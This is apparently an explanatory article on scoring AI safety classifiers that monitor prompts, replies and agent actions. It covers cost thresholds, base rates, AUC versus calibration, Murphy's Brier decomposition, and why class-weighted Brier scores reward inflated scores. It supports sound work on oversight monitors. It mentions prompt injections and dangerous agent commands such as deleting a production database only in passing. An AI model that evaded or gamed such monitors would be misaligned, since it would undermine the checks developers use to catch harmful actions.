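# Cost-weighted Brier scores for AI safety classifiers, and whether Murphy's decomposition separates detection ability from calibration

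## What a safety classifier's score is for, and what a miss costs

A safety classifier is a program that estimates whether an AI system's input or output is harmful. It may check a user's prompt, the model's reply, or an action that an AI agent is about to take, such as deleting files. Developers run classifiers alongside their main models because a model's own training does not stop every dangerous request. Many classifiers return a number instead of a yes or no. OpenAI's guide to its moderation models, for example, describes a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories of content, with higher values meaning higher confidence that the category applies.

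The score has no effect until somebody attaches an action to it, usually by setting a threshold. *Reflex-Guard* (2026), a prompt filter, blocks any prompt whose harm probability reaches the threshold and allows the rest. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a guard for models that work in Bangla, refuses a prompt when the probability of "unsafe" is at least 0.43, sends it to review when no class is probable enough, and otherwise allows it. OpenAI's guide advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block.

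Review does not always produce the right answer, though. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved a coding agent's commands. Each tester saw one clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while the company's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. From here on, "flagging" an item means either blocking it or sending it for review, and either can produce the wrong result.

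### Misses and false alarms

A miss is a harmful item that the system lets through, such as a weapons request that passes as chemistry homework. A false alarm is a harmless item that the classifier flags, such as a real chemistry homework question. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) treats a miss as a critical failure and a false alarm as a loss of usefulness, and most guard developers seem to agree.

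The clearest public example is Claude Fable 5, which the AI developer Anthropic released in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company expected and accepted many false alarms because misuse of the model in biology could be catastrophic. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) uses the term "safety margin" for this policy of deliberately blocking requests that are probably benign but have a small chance of being harmful. Anthropic narrowed the classifier in August, which cut biology-related interventions by about 85% in its tests, but again chose a wide margin for Fable 5.1 in September.

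The cost of a false alarm depends on what happens after the flag, and developers have put some effort into reducing it. When a biology question triggers Fable 5's classifier, a less capable model answers it instead. OpenAI's cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, but users can retry a blocked prompt on a weaker model. In the two-stage system of Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a flag at the first stage only passes the exchange to a stronger classifier, so more false alarms are acceptable at that stage. These arrangements lower the cost of a false alarm and leave the cost of a miss about the same, which raises the cost of a miss relative to that of a false alarm.

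### The cost threshold

That ratio determines where the threshold should be. Suppose an item has score *s*, and suppose for now that *s* really is the probability that the item is harmful. Letting the item through costs something only if it is harmful, so the expected cost of allowing it is *s* × (cost of a miss). Flagging costs something only if the item is harmless, so the expected cost of flagging it is (1 − *s*) × (cost of a false alarm). Flagging is the cheaper action when

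*s* × (cost of a miss) > (1 − *s*) × (cost of a false alarm).

Divide both sides by the cost of a false alarm and write λ for the cost ratio, the cost of one miss divided by the cost of one false alarm. The condition becomes *s*λ > 1 − *s*, which rearranges to

*s* > 1/(1 + λ) = *c*.

The number *c* is the cost threshold. If the two errors are equally bad, λ is 1 and *c* is 0.5. If a miss is 9 times as costly as a false alarm, *c* is 0.1, and if it is 99 times as costly, *c* is 0.01. In the last case, if a false alarm costs 1 unit and a request has a 2% chance of being harmful, allowing the request costs 0.02 × 99 = 1.98 units on average, and flagging it costs 0.98. The developer should therefore flag the request even though it is 98% likely to be innocent, which can look like sloppy engineering to a user whose innocent request is flagged.

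*Weighted Brier Score* (Zhu, Zheng and Chan, 2024), which is about medical risk prediction, credits this result to Pauker and Kassirer (1975) and Elkan (2001), among others. Its version starts from four costs, one for each combination of action and truth, so the cost of a miss has to mean the cost of letting a harmful item through *minus* the cost of catching it. The subtraction matters if catching is imperfect. When a flagged request goes to a weaker model that still gives an attacker some help, the catch has a cost of its own, and λ is smaller than the size of the catastrophe alone would suggest.

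The formula can also be inverted, so a threshold *c* implies a cost ratio of (1 − *c*)/*c*. *Reflex-Guard* gives 0.03 and 0.50 as example thresholds. The first implies that a miss is about 32 times as bad as a false alarm, and the second that they are equally bad. The 0.43 in *BanglaVeilGuard* implies a ratio of only 1.3. Anyone building a guard is unlikely to think a miss is only that much worse, so the developers probably didn't base the threshold on costs. They chose it on a development set to balance the unsafe prompts caught against the safe ones flagged, and it works there whether or not 0.43 means a 43% chance of harm. This tuning is reasonable, but when the costs change, developers can compute the new threshold only if the score is a real probability. Otherwise they have to search for it again. OpenAI also warns in its guide that it expects to keep upgrading the model behind its scores,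 and that custom policies relying on them may need recalibration over time.

### The base rate

The base rate is the share of items that are harmful in the population being scored. If 5 requests in 1,000 are harmful, the base rate is 0.5%. It does not appear in the formula for *c*, because a true probability already takes it into account, but it strongly affects whether a given score is a true probability. The moderation and safety test sets that Messoudi and Mansar used are between 44% and 67% harmful. In the test set of *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), 3.56% of the 6,998 prompt-response pairs are harmful. Suppose an item's features are equally common among harmful and harmless items. It should score 0.5 where half of all items are harmful, but 0.036 in the second test set. A classifier calibrated on a balanced benchmark will therefore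 overestimate the probability of harm in ordinary traffic, unless someone corrects for the difference in base rate.

A low base rate also makes false alarms a larger share of what a classifier flags. One classifier on the 3.56% set, which was given only the prompts and had no training on that set's labels, caught 73% of the harmful pairs, but about 95 of every 100 items it flagged were harmless.

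Costs and base rate together decide which of two settings is better. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks an agent's actions in two stages. The first stage alone blocks 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones. With the second stage added, the system blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and misses 17% of dangerous ones. (The miss rates are rough because they come from just 52 real cases.) Suppose, for illustration, that one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Then in 100,000 actions, the first stage alone would have about 10 fewer misses than the full system but about 8,100 more false alarms. It is the better setting only if a miss is more than about 780 times as costly as a false alarm. If one action in 100 is dangerous, the break-even ratio drops to about 77. Neither ratio is unreasonable, since Anthropic notes that a false alarm usually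 leads to a single retry, while the misses could include a deleted production database.

### Ranking well and being calibrated

So far we have assumed that *s* is a true probability. Real scores can fall short of that in two different ways, which a small invented data set illustrates. It has 100 requests, 10 of them harmful, so the base rate is 0.10. The requests fall into three groups, and two invented classifiers score them.

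| Group | Requests | Harmful | Share harmful | Score from classifier A | Score from classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Borderline | 10 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Suspicious | 10 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Detection ability is how well the scores separate harmful items from harmless ones, regardless of the scores' actual values. It is usually shown with an ROC curve, which plots the share of harmful items caught against the share of harmless items flagged as the threshold falls. For classifier A, a threshold between 0.5 and 0.9 flags only the suspicious group, which catches 8 of the 10 harmful requests along with 2 of the 90 harmless ones. Lowering the threshold to just under 0.5 catches all 10 harmful requests but flags 10 of the harmless ones.

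The area under this curve (AUC) summarizes it in one number. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item has a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. The data set has 10 × 90 = 900 such pairs, and by this count classifier A ranks 880 of them correctly, for an AUC of 0.978. A perfect ranking would give 1, and random scores would give 0.5 on average.

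Calibration is a different property. A classifier is calibrated if, among items with score *s*, a share *s* is harmful. For example, one in five requests that score 0.2 should be harmful. Classifier A is miscalibrated at every score it gives. It scores ordinary requests 0.1, although none of them is harmful, and borderline requests 0.5, although only 20% of them are harmful.

Even a classifier that ranks requests very well can lead to costly decisions if its scores are wrong. Suppose a miss costs 99 units and a false alarm costs 1, so that the cost threshold is 0.01. Classifier A's scores are all above 0.01, so the rule flags all 100 requests, and the 90 false alarms cost 90 units. Flagging only the borderline and suspicious groups would have cost 10 units, with no misses. Dividing all of A's scores by 100 gives 0.001, 0.005 and 0.009, which leaves the order of the requests and the AUC unchanged.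 But every score is now below 0.01, so the rule flags nothing, and the ten misses cost 990 units.

Calibration rules this out. Messoudi and Mansar prove that if scores are exactly calibrated, the share of harmful items among those below a threshold cannot exceed the threshold. With A's shrunken scores, 10% of the requests below 0.01 are harmful. Real classifiers can be poorly calibrated too. On one test set of prompt injections (hidden instructions meant to hijack a model), Messoudi and Mansar found a guard with an AUC of 0.968 whose scores differed from the observed frequencies by 0.474 on average.

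Classifier B has the opposite defect. It gives every request a score of 0.1, which is the base rate of harmful requests, so it is perfectly calibrated. But it is useless for telling harmful requests from harmless ones, with an AUC of 0.5. At a cost threshold of 0.01, it too flags everything and costs 90 units.

A and B therefore incur the same loss but need different fixes. A developer can fix A with a lookup table that replaces 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 with the frequencies 0, 0.2 and 0.8. B's scores don't distinguish harmful cases from harmless ones, so no table can fix it and the developer has to build a better classifier. This is the practical reason to measure detection and calibration separately.

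### One number for both

The Brier score depends on both properties. It is the mean of (*s* − *y*)², where *s* is the classifier's score and *y* is 1 for a harmful item and 0 for a harmless one. Lower is better. A harmful request with a score of 0.9 adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the sum, and a harmless one with the same score adds 0.81. Over the 100 requests, classifier A gets 0.050 and classifier B gets 0.090. Dividing A's scores by 100 raises its Brier score to 0.098, which is worse than B's.

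The Brier score is appealing partly because it is a proper scoring rule, meaning a penalty whose expected value is lowest when the classifier reports the true probability. For a borderline request with a 0.2 chance of harm, the expected squared error is 0.16 if the classifier reports 0.2, 0.25 if it reports 0.5, and 0.20 if it reports 0. Because only the true probability reaches the minimum, the rule is strictly proper. Many natural-looking penalties are not proper. The absolute difference between *s* and *y* has an expected value of 0.2 + 0.6*s* for the same request, which is lowest at *s* = 0, so training on it would reward the classifier for calling borderline requests perfectly safe.

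The Brier score has two weaknesses as a guide to safety. It does not show whether a bad result comes from poor detection or poor calibration, although Murphy's decomposition is supposed to separate the two. It also penalizes errors in both directions equally. A score of 0.1 on a harmful request receives a penalty of 0.81, and so does a score of 0.9 on a harmless one. Zhu and colleagues explain this second weakness in terms of decisions. The ordinary Brier score gives equal weight to every cost threshold between 0 and 1, so for a developer whose threshold is 0.01, it mostly averages over decisions the developer will never make.

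Does Murphy's decomposition separate detection ability from calibration? Can a developer make the score reflect the greater harm of a miss without distorting the part that measures calibration?

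## How Murphy's decomposition splits the Brier score

The Brier score mixes calibration with detection, as Prati and Johari (2026) point out in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, and weather forecasters had to deal with this long before AI developers did. According to Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Sanders (1963) first split the Brier score in two, with one term for calibration and one for everything else. Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, then proposed a split into three terms:

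Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the penalty for miscalibration, so a lower value is better, despite the name. Resolution is the credit for sorting items into groups with different rates of harm. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate.

### Comparing three sets of scores

Murphy's own derivation is long. Siegert (2016), in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, found a much shorter one, which compares three sets of scores for the same items:

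- the original scores, which for classifier A are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9;
- the recalibrated scores, which replace each original score with the share of harmful items among those that received it (0, 0.2 and 0.8 for A);
- a constant score equal to the base rate, here 0.1 for every request.

On the 100 requests, these have Brier scores of 0.050, 0.032 and 0.090. Now write the original Brier score in a roundabout way:

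Brier(original) = [Brier(original) − Brier(recalibrated)] − [Brier(constant) − Brier(recalibrated)] + Brier(constant).

This is trivially true because the added terms cancel. Siegert showed that the three brackets are exactly Murphy's reliability, resolution and uncertainty. For classifier A they are 0.018, 0.058 and 0.090, so its Brier score is 0.018 − 0.058 + 0.090 = 0.050. For classifier B all three sets of scores are the same, so reliability and resolution are both 0 and its Brier score equals the uncertainty, 0.090.

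To get Murphy's formulas from the brackets, take a group of *n* items that share a score, and let *f* be the share of them that are harmful. Suppose every item in the group gets some score *x*. The harmful items each contribute (1 − *x*)² and the harmless ones *x*², so the group's total squared error is

*nf*(1 − *x*)² + *n*(1 − *f*)*x*² = *n*[(*x* − *f*)² + *f*(1 − *f*)].

Only the first term in the square brackets depends on *x*. It is zero at *x* = *f*, so the recalibrated score is the best single score for the group. Using the original score *s* instead adds *n*(*s* − *f*)² to the error, and using the base rate *b* adds *n*(*b* − *f*)². Summing over the groups and dividing by the total number of items *N* gives

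reliability = Σ (*n*/*N*)(*s* − *f*)²,

resolution = Σ (*n*/*N*)(*f* − *b*)²,

uncertainty = *b*(1 − *b*).

The last line comes from treating the whole data set as one group with *x* = *f* = *b*. Reliability and resolution are averages of squares, so neither can be negative.

If every item has a different score, each recalibrated score is 0 or 1, so reliability equals the whole Brier score and resolution equals uncertainty, whatever the classifier does. For this reason, *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) calls the split useful only when several items share a predicted probability. Developers whose classifiers return continuous scores usually group similar scores into bins first, which introduces its own errors.

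Sources use different names for these terms. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) calls reliability "miscalibration" (MCB) and resolution "discrimination ability" (DSC). Berta and colleagues call resolution "sharpness", but the forecast-verification guide from CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, uses that word for the tendency to give extreme scores, whether right or wrong. Berta and colleagues also sum the squared error over both classes, which doubles every figure for a yes-or-no outcome.

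### An example with a base rate of 1%

The next data set is closer to the traffic a deployed classifier might receive. It has 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, and the classifier gives each request one of four scores.

| Score | Requests | Harmful | Share harmful | Contribution to resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9,000 | 9 | 0.001 | 0.0000729 |
| 0.02 | 800 | 16 | 0.02 | 0.0000080 |
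| 0.30 | 150 | 45 | 0.30 | 0.0012615 |
| 0.60 | 50 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.0017405 |

Each score equals the share of harmful requests in its group, so reliability is 0. The last column shows each group's share of the traffic times the squared difference between its rate of harm and the base rate. For the top group this is 0.005 × (0.60 − 0.01)² = 0.0017405. The column sums to the resolution, 0.0030829. Uncertainty is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, so the Brier score is 0.0099 − 0.0030829 = 0.0068171.

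The 200 requests in the top two groups account for 97% of the resolution. The 800 requests with a score of 0.02 are twice as likely to be harmful as the average request, but they add little to the resolution because the squared difference between 0.02 and the average rate of 0.01 is so small.

The Brier score of 0.0068 is low mainly because the uncertainty is only 0.0099, which is what a classifier would get by scoring every request 0.01. Kolassa's *The Brier score and its decomposition* works through a case with 64 predictions and 30 successes, where the Brier score is 0.199, about 29 times as high, but the uncertainty is 0.249. The classifier here removes 31% of the uncertainty and Kolassa's forecaster removes about 25%, before a small loss to miscalibration, so the two differ much less in quality than in Brier score.

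We can distort the scores in two ways. Version B1 assigns 0.90 to the group that should get 0.60, and version B2 assigns 0.005 to the group that should get 0.02. Each version leaves all other scores unchanged. Neither is related to classifier B.

In B1 the distorted group is 0.5% of the traffic and its score is off by 0.30, so reliability is 0.005 × 0.30² = 0.00045. In B2 the group is 8% of the traffic but its score is off by only 0.015, so reliability is 0.08 × 0.015² = 0.000018. The Brier scores rise by these amounts, to 0.0072671 and 0.0068351. Resolution is still 0.0030829 in both versions because each group contains the same requests as before.

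The reliability term is 25 times as high for B1 as for B2, which means B1 is worse calibrated by this measure. A developer with a cost threshold of 0.01 would probably still prefer B1, because it changes none of that developer's decisions, while B2 lets through 800 requests that the original scores would have flagged, including 16 harmful ones.

### Why relabelling leaves resolution unchanged

The two distortions illustrate that, in general, scores affect resolution only by determining which items belong to the same group. This follows from the formula for resolution, which contains only the size of each group, the share of each group that is harmful, and the base rate.

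Suppose a developer replaces every score *s* with *g*(*s*), where *g* is one-to-one, meaning it never gives two different scores the same new value. Two items then share a new score exactly when they shared an old one, so the groups keep the same sizes and rates of harm. Resolution and the base rate therefore stay the same, and any change in the Brier score is a change in reliability.

Dividing classifier A's scores by 100, for example, leaves its resolution at 0.058 and raises its reliability from 0.018 to 0.066.

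Gruber and Buettner (2022), in *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond*, prove the same invariance for proper scoring rules in general and use it to estimate how much recalibration reduces calibration error. Calibration error is hard to estimate, but the Brier score is easy to estimate, and if a recalibration method is one-to-one, the drop in the Brier score equals the drop in calibration error. Temperature scaling, a common method that divides a classifier's log-odds by a constant, is one-to-one, but a method that merges scores is not. Gruber and Buettner warn that restricting a yes-or-no classifier to two distinct output values can calibrate it perfectly and preserve its accuracy, but the classifier would lose much of its resolution.

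### Reversed scores

The relabelling only has to be one-to-one, so it can even reverse the order of the scores. Suppose a developer reads the wrong output of the classifier and records the probability that a request is *safe*, so that every score *s* becomes 1 − *s*. The 9,000 least suspicious requests now score 0.999, and the 50 most suspicious get the lowest score, 0.40.

| Scores | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | AUC |
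|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.00308 | 0.00682 | 0.939 |
| Version B1 | 0.00045 | 0.00308 | 0.00727 | 0.939 |
| Version B2 | 0.000018 | 0.00308 | 0.00684 | 0.939 |
| Reversed | 0.97273 | 0.00308 | 0.97955 | 0.061 |

The AUC falls from 0.939 to 0.061, which is far worse than guessing. Resolution is supposed to measure detection, yet it does not change, because the reversed scores still sort requests into the same four groups. Anyone who knew about the mistake could undo it completely. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (Pohle, 2020) treats resolution as a measure of information content for this reason, and gives the example of a forecaster who always gets the sign wrong and is therefore badly calibrated but still informative.

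CAWCR's guide distinguishes resolution from discrimination. A forecast has resolution if outcomes differ from one forecast value to another. It has discrimination if it predicts an outcome more often when that outcome occurs than when it does not. The reversed classifier has resolution but lacks discrimination.

In Murphy's decomposition, reversing the scores therefore raises only the reliability term, which jumps to 0.97. A developer who saw only that number might conclude that the classifier was wildly overconfident, when its scores are actually reversed. The AUC would reveal the reversal, so it makes sense to report it alongside the decomposition.

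AUC and resolution behave alike when a relabelling keeps scores in the same order. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) rescales a calibrated forecast to the range from 3/8 to 5/8 by dividing it by 4 and adding 3/8. This leaves the ROC curve unchanged but destroys calibration. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) prove in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* that any relabelling that never reverses the order of two scores preserves the ROC curve, except where it creates ties. Ties can lower resolution too, because they merge groups.

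### The same split for every proper score

Nothing so far depends much on the squared error. Siegert's roundabout equation holds for any penalty whatsoever, although the brackets may then lack a clear meaning. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, showed that they keep their meaning for every strictly proper scoring rule, for outcomes with any finite number of categories. (DeGroot and Fienberg had a similar result for yes-or-no outcomes in 1982, as Bröcker acknowledges.)

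The general version needs two definitions. Let *L*(*p*, *q*) be the expected penalty for reporting *p* when the true probability is *q*.

- The entropy *e*(*q*) = *L*(*q*, *q*) is the expected penalty that remains even when the classifier reports the truth.
- The divergence *d*(*p*, *q*) = *L*(*p*, *q*) − *L*(*q*, *q*) is the extra penalty for reporting *p* instead.

A scoring rule is proper exactly when the divergence is never negative. For the Brier score, the entropy is *q*(1 − *q*) and the divergence is (*p* − *q*)².

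Take a group with score *s* and a share *f* of harmful items. Its mean penalty is *L*(*s*, *f*), which by definition equals *e*(*f*) + *d*(*s*, *f*). If the group had the base rate *b* as its score, its mean penalty would be *e*(*f*) + *d*(*b*, *f*). Average this second expression over all items. The penalty for a fixed report is linear in the true probability, and *f* averages to *b*, so the result is *L*(*b*, *b*), or *e*(*b*). Hence the average of *e*(*f*) is *e*(*b*) minus the average of *d*(*b*, *f*), and

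mean penalty = *e*(*b*) − average of *d*(*b*, *f*) + average of *d*(*s*, *f*).

These are uncertainty, resolution and reliability again. The resolution term still contains no *s*, so the proof about relabelling carries over unchanged.

The sizes of the terms depend on the scoring rule. The logarithmic score penalizes a classifier by minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Its entropy is Shannon's entropy, and its divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)). In the example with 10,000 requests, uncertainty under this score is 0.0560, and resolution is 0.0285 for the original scores, B1 and B2 alike. Reliability is 0.00156 for B1 and 0.00103 for B2, so B1's term is only 1.5 times B2's, compared with 25 times under the Brier score. The logarithmic score is much more sensitive to errors near zero,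 such as reporting 0.005 for a risk of 0.02, which understates it by a factor of four. Both rules are strictly proper and separate reliability from resolution, but they weight the same miscalibration differently.

### More informative classifiers

If resolution measures information, a more informative classifier should have higher resolution. Bröcker makes this precise using sufficiency, a concept that also comes from DeGroot and Fienberg. Informally, one classifier is sufficient for another if someone who sees only the first classifier's scores could use them, adding random noise if necessary, to produce scores with the same statistical relation to the outcomes as the second classifier's. In the simplest case, the second classifier's scores are a function of the first's.

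If a developer merges the top two groups in the example, all 200 requests in them get one score. Of these requests, 75 are harmful, so the calibrated score is 0.375. The four-score classifier is sufficient for this coarser one because the merged score can be computed from the original scores. The coarser classifier is not sufficient for the original, since a developer who sees only 0.375 can't tell whether a request came from the 0.30 or the 0.60 group.

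Bröcker proves that a sufficient classifier has at least as much resolution as the one it can imitate, under any strictly proper score. The difference in resolution equals the average divergence between the two classifiers' recalibrated scores. Here the difference is 0.015 × (0.375 − 0.30)² + 0.005 × (0.375 − 0.60)² = 0.0003375, so resolution falls from 0.0030829 to 0.0027454.

The theorem is about resolution, and Bröcker warns against extending it to the total score. The merged classifier is calibrated, so its Brier score is 0.0099 − 0.0027454 = 0.0071546. Version B1 has a worse Brier score, 0.0072671, even though it distinguishes all four groups and the merged classifier's outputs can be computed exactly from its own. A developer who chose the classifier with the lower Brier score would lose information that a one-line correction to B1 would have made usable.

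Sufficiency also leaves many pairs of classifiers unranked. Suppose another developer merges the *bottom* two groups instead, perhaps by rounding scores to one decimal place, and then recalibrates. The merged group contains 9,800 requests, 25 of them harmful, and each request gets a score of about 0.0026. The two merged classifiers compare as follows.

| Classifier | Resolution, Brier score | Resolution, logarithmic score |
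|---|---|---|
| All four groups | 0.00308 | 0.0285 |
| Top two merged | 0.00275 | 0.0278 |
| Bottom two merged | 0.00306 | 0.0260 |

Merging the bottom groups does almost no harm to the Brier score, and merging the top groups does more. Under the logarithmic score, merging the bottom groups is the bigger loss. Neither merged classifier is sufficient for the other, since either kind of sufficiency would make the two scores agree on which is better. Bröcker thought it plausible that rankings of such pairs would depend on the scoring rule, and this example confirms it. "Detection ability" is therefore not a single quantity, because different proper scores give different weights to the distinctions a classifier makes.

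### In what sense the two parts are separate

Berta and colleagues explain reliability and resolution using lookup tables that turn a classifier's scores into new scores. Of all possible tables, the one with the lowest expected penalty gives the recalibrated scores. Reliability is how much this table lowers the classifier's expected penalty. Resolution is how much lower the expected penalty is with this table than with the best constant score.

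They use this to improve training. When they trained an image classifier, the calibration error and the rest of the loss reached their lowest points at different times, so the usual practice of stopping at the lowest total loss minimized neither. They propose stopping when the loss after temperature scaling is lowest, then recalibrating. In their tests on image data, this gave a lower final loss than the usual practice followed by the same recalibration, but the results on small tabular data sets were noisier.

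The Brier score that remains after applying the best table is uncertainty minus resolution, which is 0.0068 in the example with four groups. This remainder does not show how much a better classifier could lower the score. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give a case in which half of all items have a 0.9 chance of being positive, the other half have a 0.1 chance, and the classifier scores everything 0.5. The classifier is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. A classifier that told the halves apart would remove 0.16 of this, and the other 0.09 is noise that no classifier with the same inputs could remove. Murphy's decomposition does not separate the 0.16 from the 0.09.

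The separation is also one-sided, because changing the groups can affect reliability, while changing the numbers on the groups cannot affect resolution. For example, retraining might slightly improve the calibrated classifier with four scores, so that ten harmful requests move up from the 0.30 group to the 0.60 group and ten harmless ones move down, while the four scores stay the same. The 0.60 group is now 80% harmful and the 0.30 group is 23% harmful. Resolution rises from 0.00308 to 0.00395, as it should. Reliability also rises, from 0 to 0.00027, because 0.60 and 0.30 no longer match the rates of harm in their groups. The Brier score still improves, to 0.00622, but a developer who watched only reliability would think the new model was worse.

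Resolution therefore depends on how a classifier groups requests, while reliability also depends on the probabilities it assigns to them. If two classifiers sort requests into the same groups, any difference between their Brier scores is a difference in calibration. If they sort requests differently, both resolution and reliability can differ, so a developer has to recalibrate each classifier before comparing how well they detect harm.

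## Two ways to make misses count more: weighting harmful cases or weighting thresholds

The obvious way to make misses count more in the Brier score is to multiply the squared error on harmful items by the cost ratio λ. A harmful request then adds λ(1 − *s*)² to the total, and a harmless one still adds *s*², which gives a class-weighted Brier score. Gerds and colleagues proposed a version for risk prediction in 2008, with one weight for cases and another for controls. Prati and Johari show that it is a weighted sum of the mean squared error on positive items and the mean squared error on negative ones. It takes about one line of code to implement, but a classifier can improve its expected score by reporting the wrong probabilities.

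### Why class weights reward inflated scores

Suppose a request has a true probability *p* of being harmful and the classifier gives it the score *s*. The expected penalty is

λ*p*(1 − *s*)² + (1 − *p*)*s*².

The slope of this expression in *s* is 2(1 − *p*)*s* − 2λ*p*(1 − *s*), which is zero at

*s* = λ*p*/(λ*p* + 1 − *p*).

Unless λ is 1, the best score differs from *p* for every probability strictly between 0 and 1, so the rule is improper for the true probability. With λ = 10 and *p* = 0.05, the best score is about 0.34. Reporting 0.05 gives an expected penalty of 0.454, while reporting 0.34 gives 0.328. The best score multiplies the true odds by λ, so odds of 1 to 19 become 10 to 19.

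The squared error is not to blame. Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, prove that the same formula holds for class-weighted versions of any differentiable, strictly proper score, including the logarithmic one. They also tested it on neural networks trained to detect pneumonia in 112,120 chest X-rays, fewer than 2% of which were positive. In three training runs, the weight on positive cases was 1, 9 and 99 times the weight on negative ones. Only the equal weights produced calibrated scores. The other scores were too high by roughly the amount the formula predicts, and applying the formula backwards,

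*p* = *s*/(*s* + λ(1 − *s*)),

brought them back into line with the observed frequencies. A developer can therefore train with class weights and still recover probabilities, provided somebody remembers what λ was.

Inflating the scores moves the cost threshold 1/(1 + λ) to exactly 0.5, so a developer can flag everything above 0.5 and get the right decisions for that cost ratio. Lazic (2025), in *A weighted-likelihood framework for class imbalance in Bayesian prediction models*, counts this as an advantage because thresholds tuned after training are often unstable. That is a fair objection to tuned thresholds, but a developer who knows the costs and has calibrated scores can compute the threshold instead of tuning it.

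A developer might mistakenly apply both methods and count the cost of misses twice. If λ is 99 and the developer compares the inflated scores with a threshold of 0.01, the system flags every request with a true probability of harm above about 0.0001. This cutoff would be right if a miss were 9,801 times as bad as a false alarm. In the earlier example with 10,000 requests, the system would flag all of them.

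### What class weights do to the reliability term

Multiplying the error on harmful items by 99 has the same effect as replacing each harmful item in the test set with 99 copies. In the 10,000-request example, the 100 harmful requests then count as much as the 9,900 harmless ones, so the classifier is in effect evaluated on a test set that is half harmful. Its scores, which are correct for traffic that is 1% harmful, are much too low for this test set.

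| Score | Weight of harmful requests | Weight of harmless requests | Weighted share harmful | Contribution to reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 891 | 8,991 | 0.090 | 0.0040 |
| 0.02 | 1,584 | 784 | 0.669 | 0.0504 |
| 0.30 | 4,455 | 105 | 0.977 | 0.1055 |
| 0.60 | 2,970 | 20 | 0.993 | 0.0234 |

Dividing by the total weight of 19,800 gives a reliability penalty of 0.183, even though the classifier's scores match the observed frequencies exactly. Resolution is 0.176 and uncertainty is 0.25, both correct for the weighted population. Only the reliability term is wrong, because it compares scores calibrated to the original population with frequencies from the weighted one.

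The total is 0.257. A classifier that scores every request 0.5 gets 0.250, so by this measure a useless classifier does better than a perfectly calibrated one that sorts requests into four informative groups. Version B1 overstates the risk in the top group, yet its reliability penalty is lower than the calibrated original's (0.161 against 0.183).

The same thing happens with real fitting procedures. Lazic fitted two models, one with class weights and one without, to 100 simulated samples, 13% of which belonged to the rarer class. Both models had an AUC of 0.83. The unweighted model had the better ordinary Brier score (0.09 against 0.18), but the weighted model had the better "balanced" Brier score (0.17 against 0.28), which gives the two classes equal weight overall. At a threshold of 0.5, the weighted model assigned 37% of the samples to the rarer class and the unweighted model 3%. Lazic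 prefers the balanced score for unbalanced data but reports that the weighted model is worse calibrated, and concludes that the choice depends on what the model is for.

Balancing the classes also unintentionally ties the cost ratio to the base rate, regardless of how much harm a miss does. A miss counts 6.7 times as much as a false alarm when the base rate is 13%, 99 times as much when it is 1%, and the same when half the benchmark is harmful.

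*Reviving Threshold-Moving* (2016) reports a related problem with computing Brier scores separately for each class. Methods that rebalance the training data had lower Brier scores on the rare class than a method whose probabilities were well calibrated on 21 of 36 data sets, because they overestimated the probability of the rare class. A classifier that gave every case a probability of 1 for the rare class would have a perfect Brier score on that class, so the paper advises caution with these scores.

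### Weighting thresholds instead

The sound method starts from decisions. Take a cost threshold *c* and suppose a developer flags every item that scores above it. Charge *c* for each false alarm and 1 − *c* for each miss. The ratio of the two charges is (1 − *c*)/*c*, which is exactly the cost ratio for which *c* is the right threshold. Then average the charges over all thresholds, using a weight function *w*(*c*) to say how much each threshold counts. A harmful item with score *s* is missed at every threshold above *s*, and a harmless one causes a false alarm at every threshold below *s*, so the penalties are

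harmful item: ∫ (1 − *c*) *w*(*c*) d*c*, from *s* to 1,

harmless item: ∫ *c* *w*(*c*) d*c*, from 0 to *s*.

With a constant weight of 2, these integrals are (1 − *s*)² and *s*², which is the Brier score. For example, a harmful request with a score of 0.30 has a penalty of 0.49, all of it from thresholds between 0.30 and 1. (Zhu and colleagues use a constant weight of 1 and get half the Brier score.)

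Schervish showed in 1989 that this recipe gives essentially every proper score for yes-or-no outcomes. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, quote his summary that scoring rules average "all simple two-decision problems into a single, more complicated, decision problem". The logarithmic score has the weight 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)), which grows without limit as *c* approaches 0 or 1. This is why, in the last section, the score was so sensitive to a classifier that reported 0.005 for a risk of 0.02.

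The recipe produces proper scores because a classifier that reports an item's true probability *p* makes the choice with the lower expected charge at every threshold *c*. With these charges, as before, that choice is to flag the item exactly when *p* is above *c*. A classifier that reports some other value *s* makes the wrong choice at exactly the thresholds between *s* and *p*. For example, version B2 reports 0.005 for a risk of 0.02, which doesn't change the expected charge at a threshold of 0.5 but raises it at 0.01.

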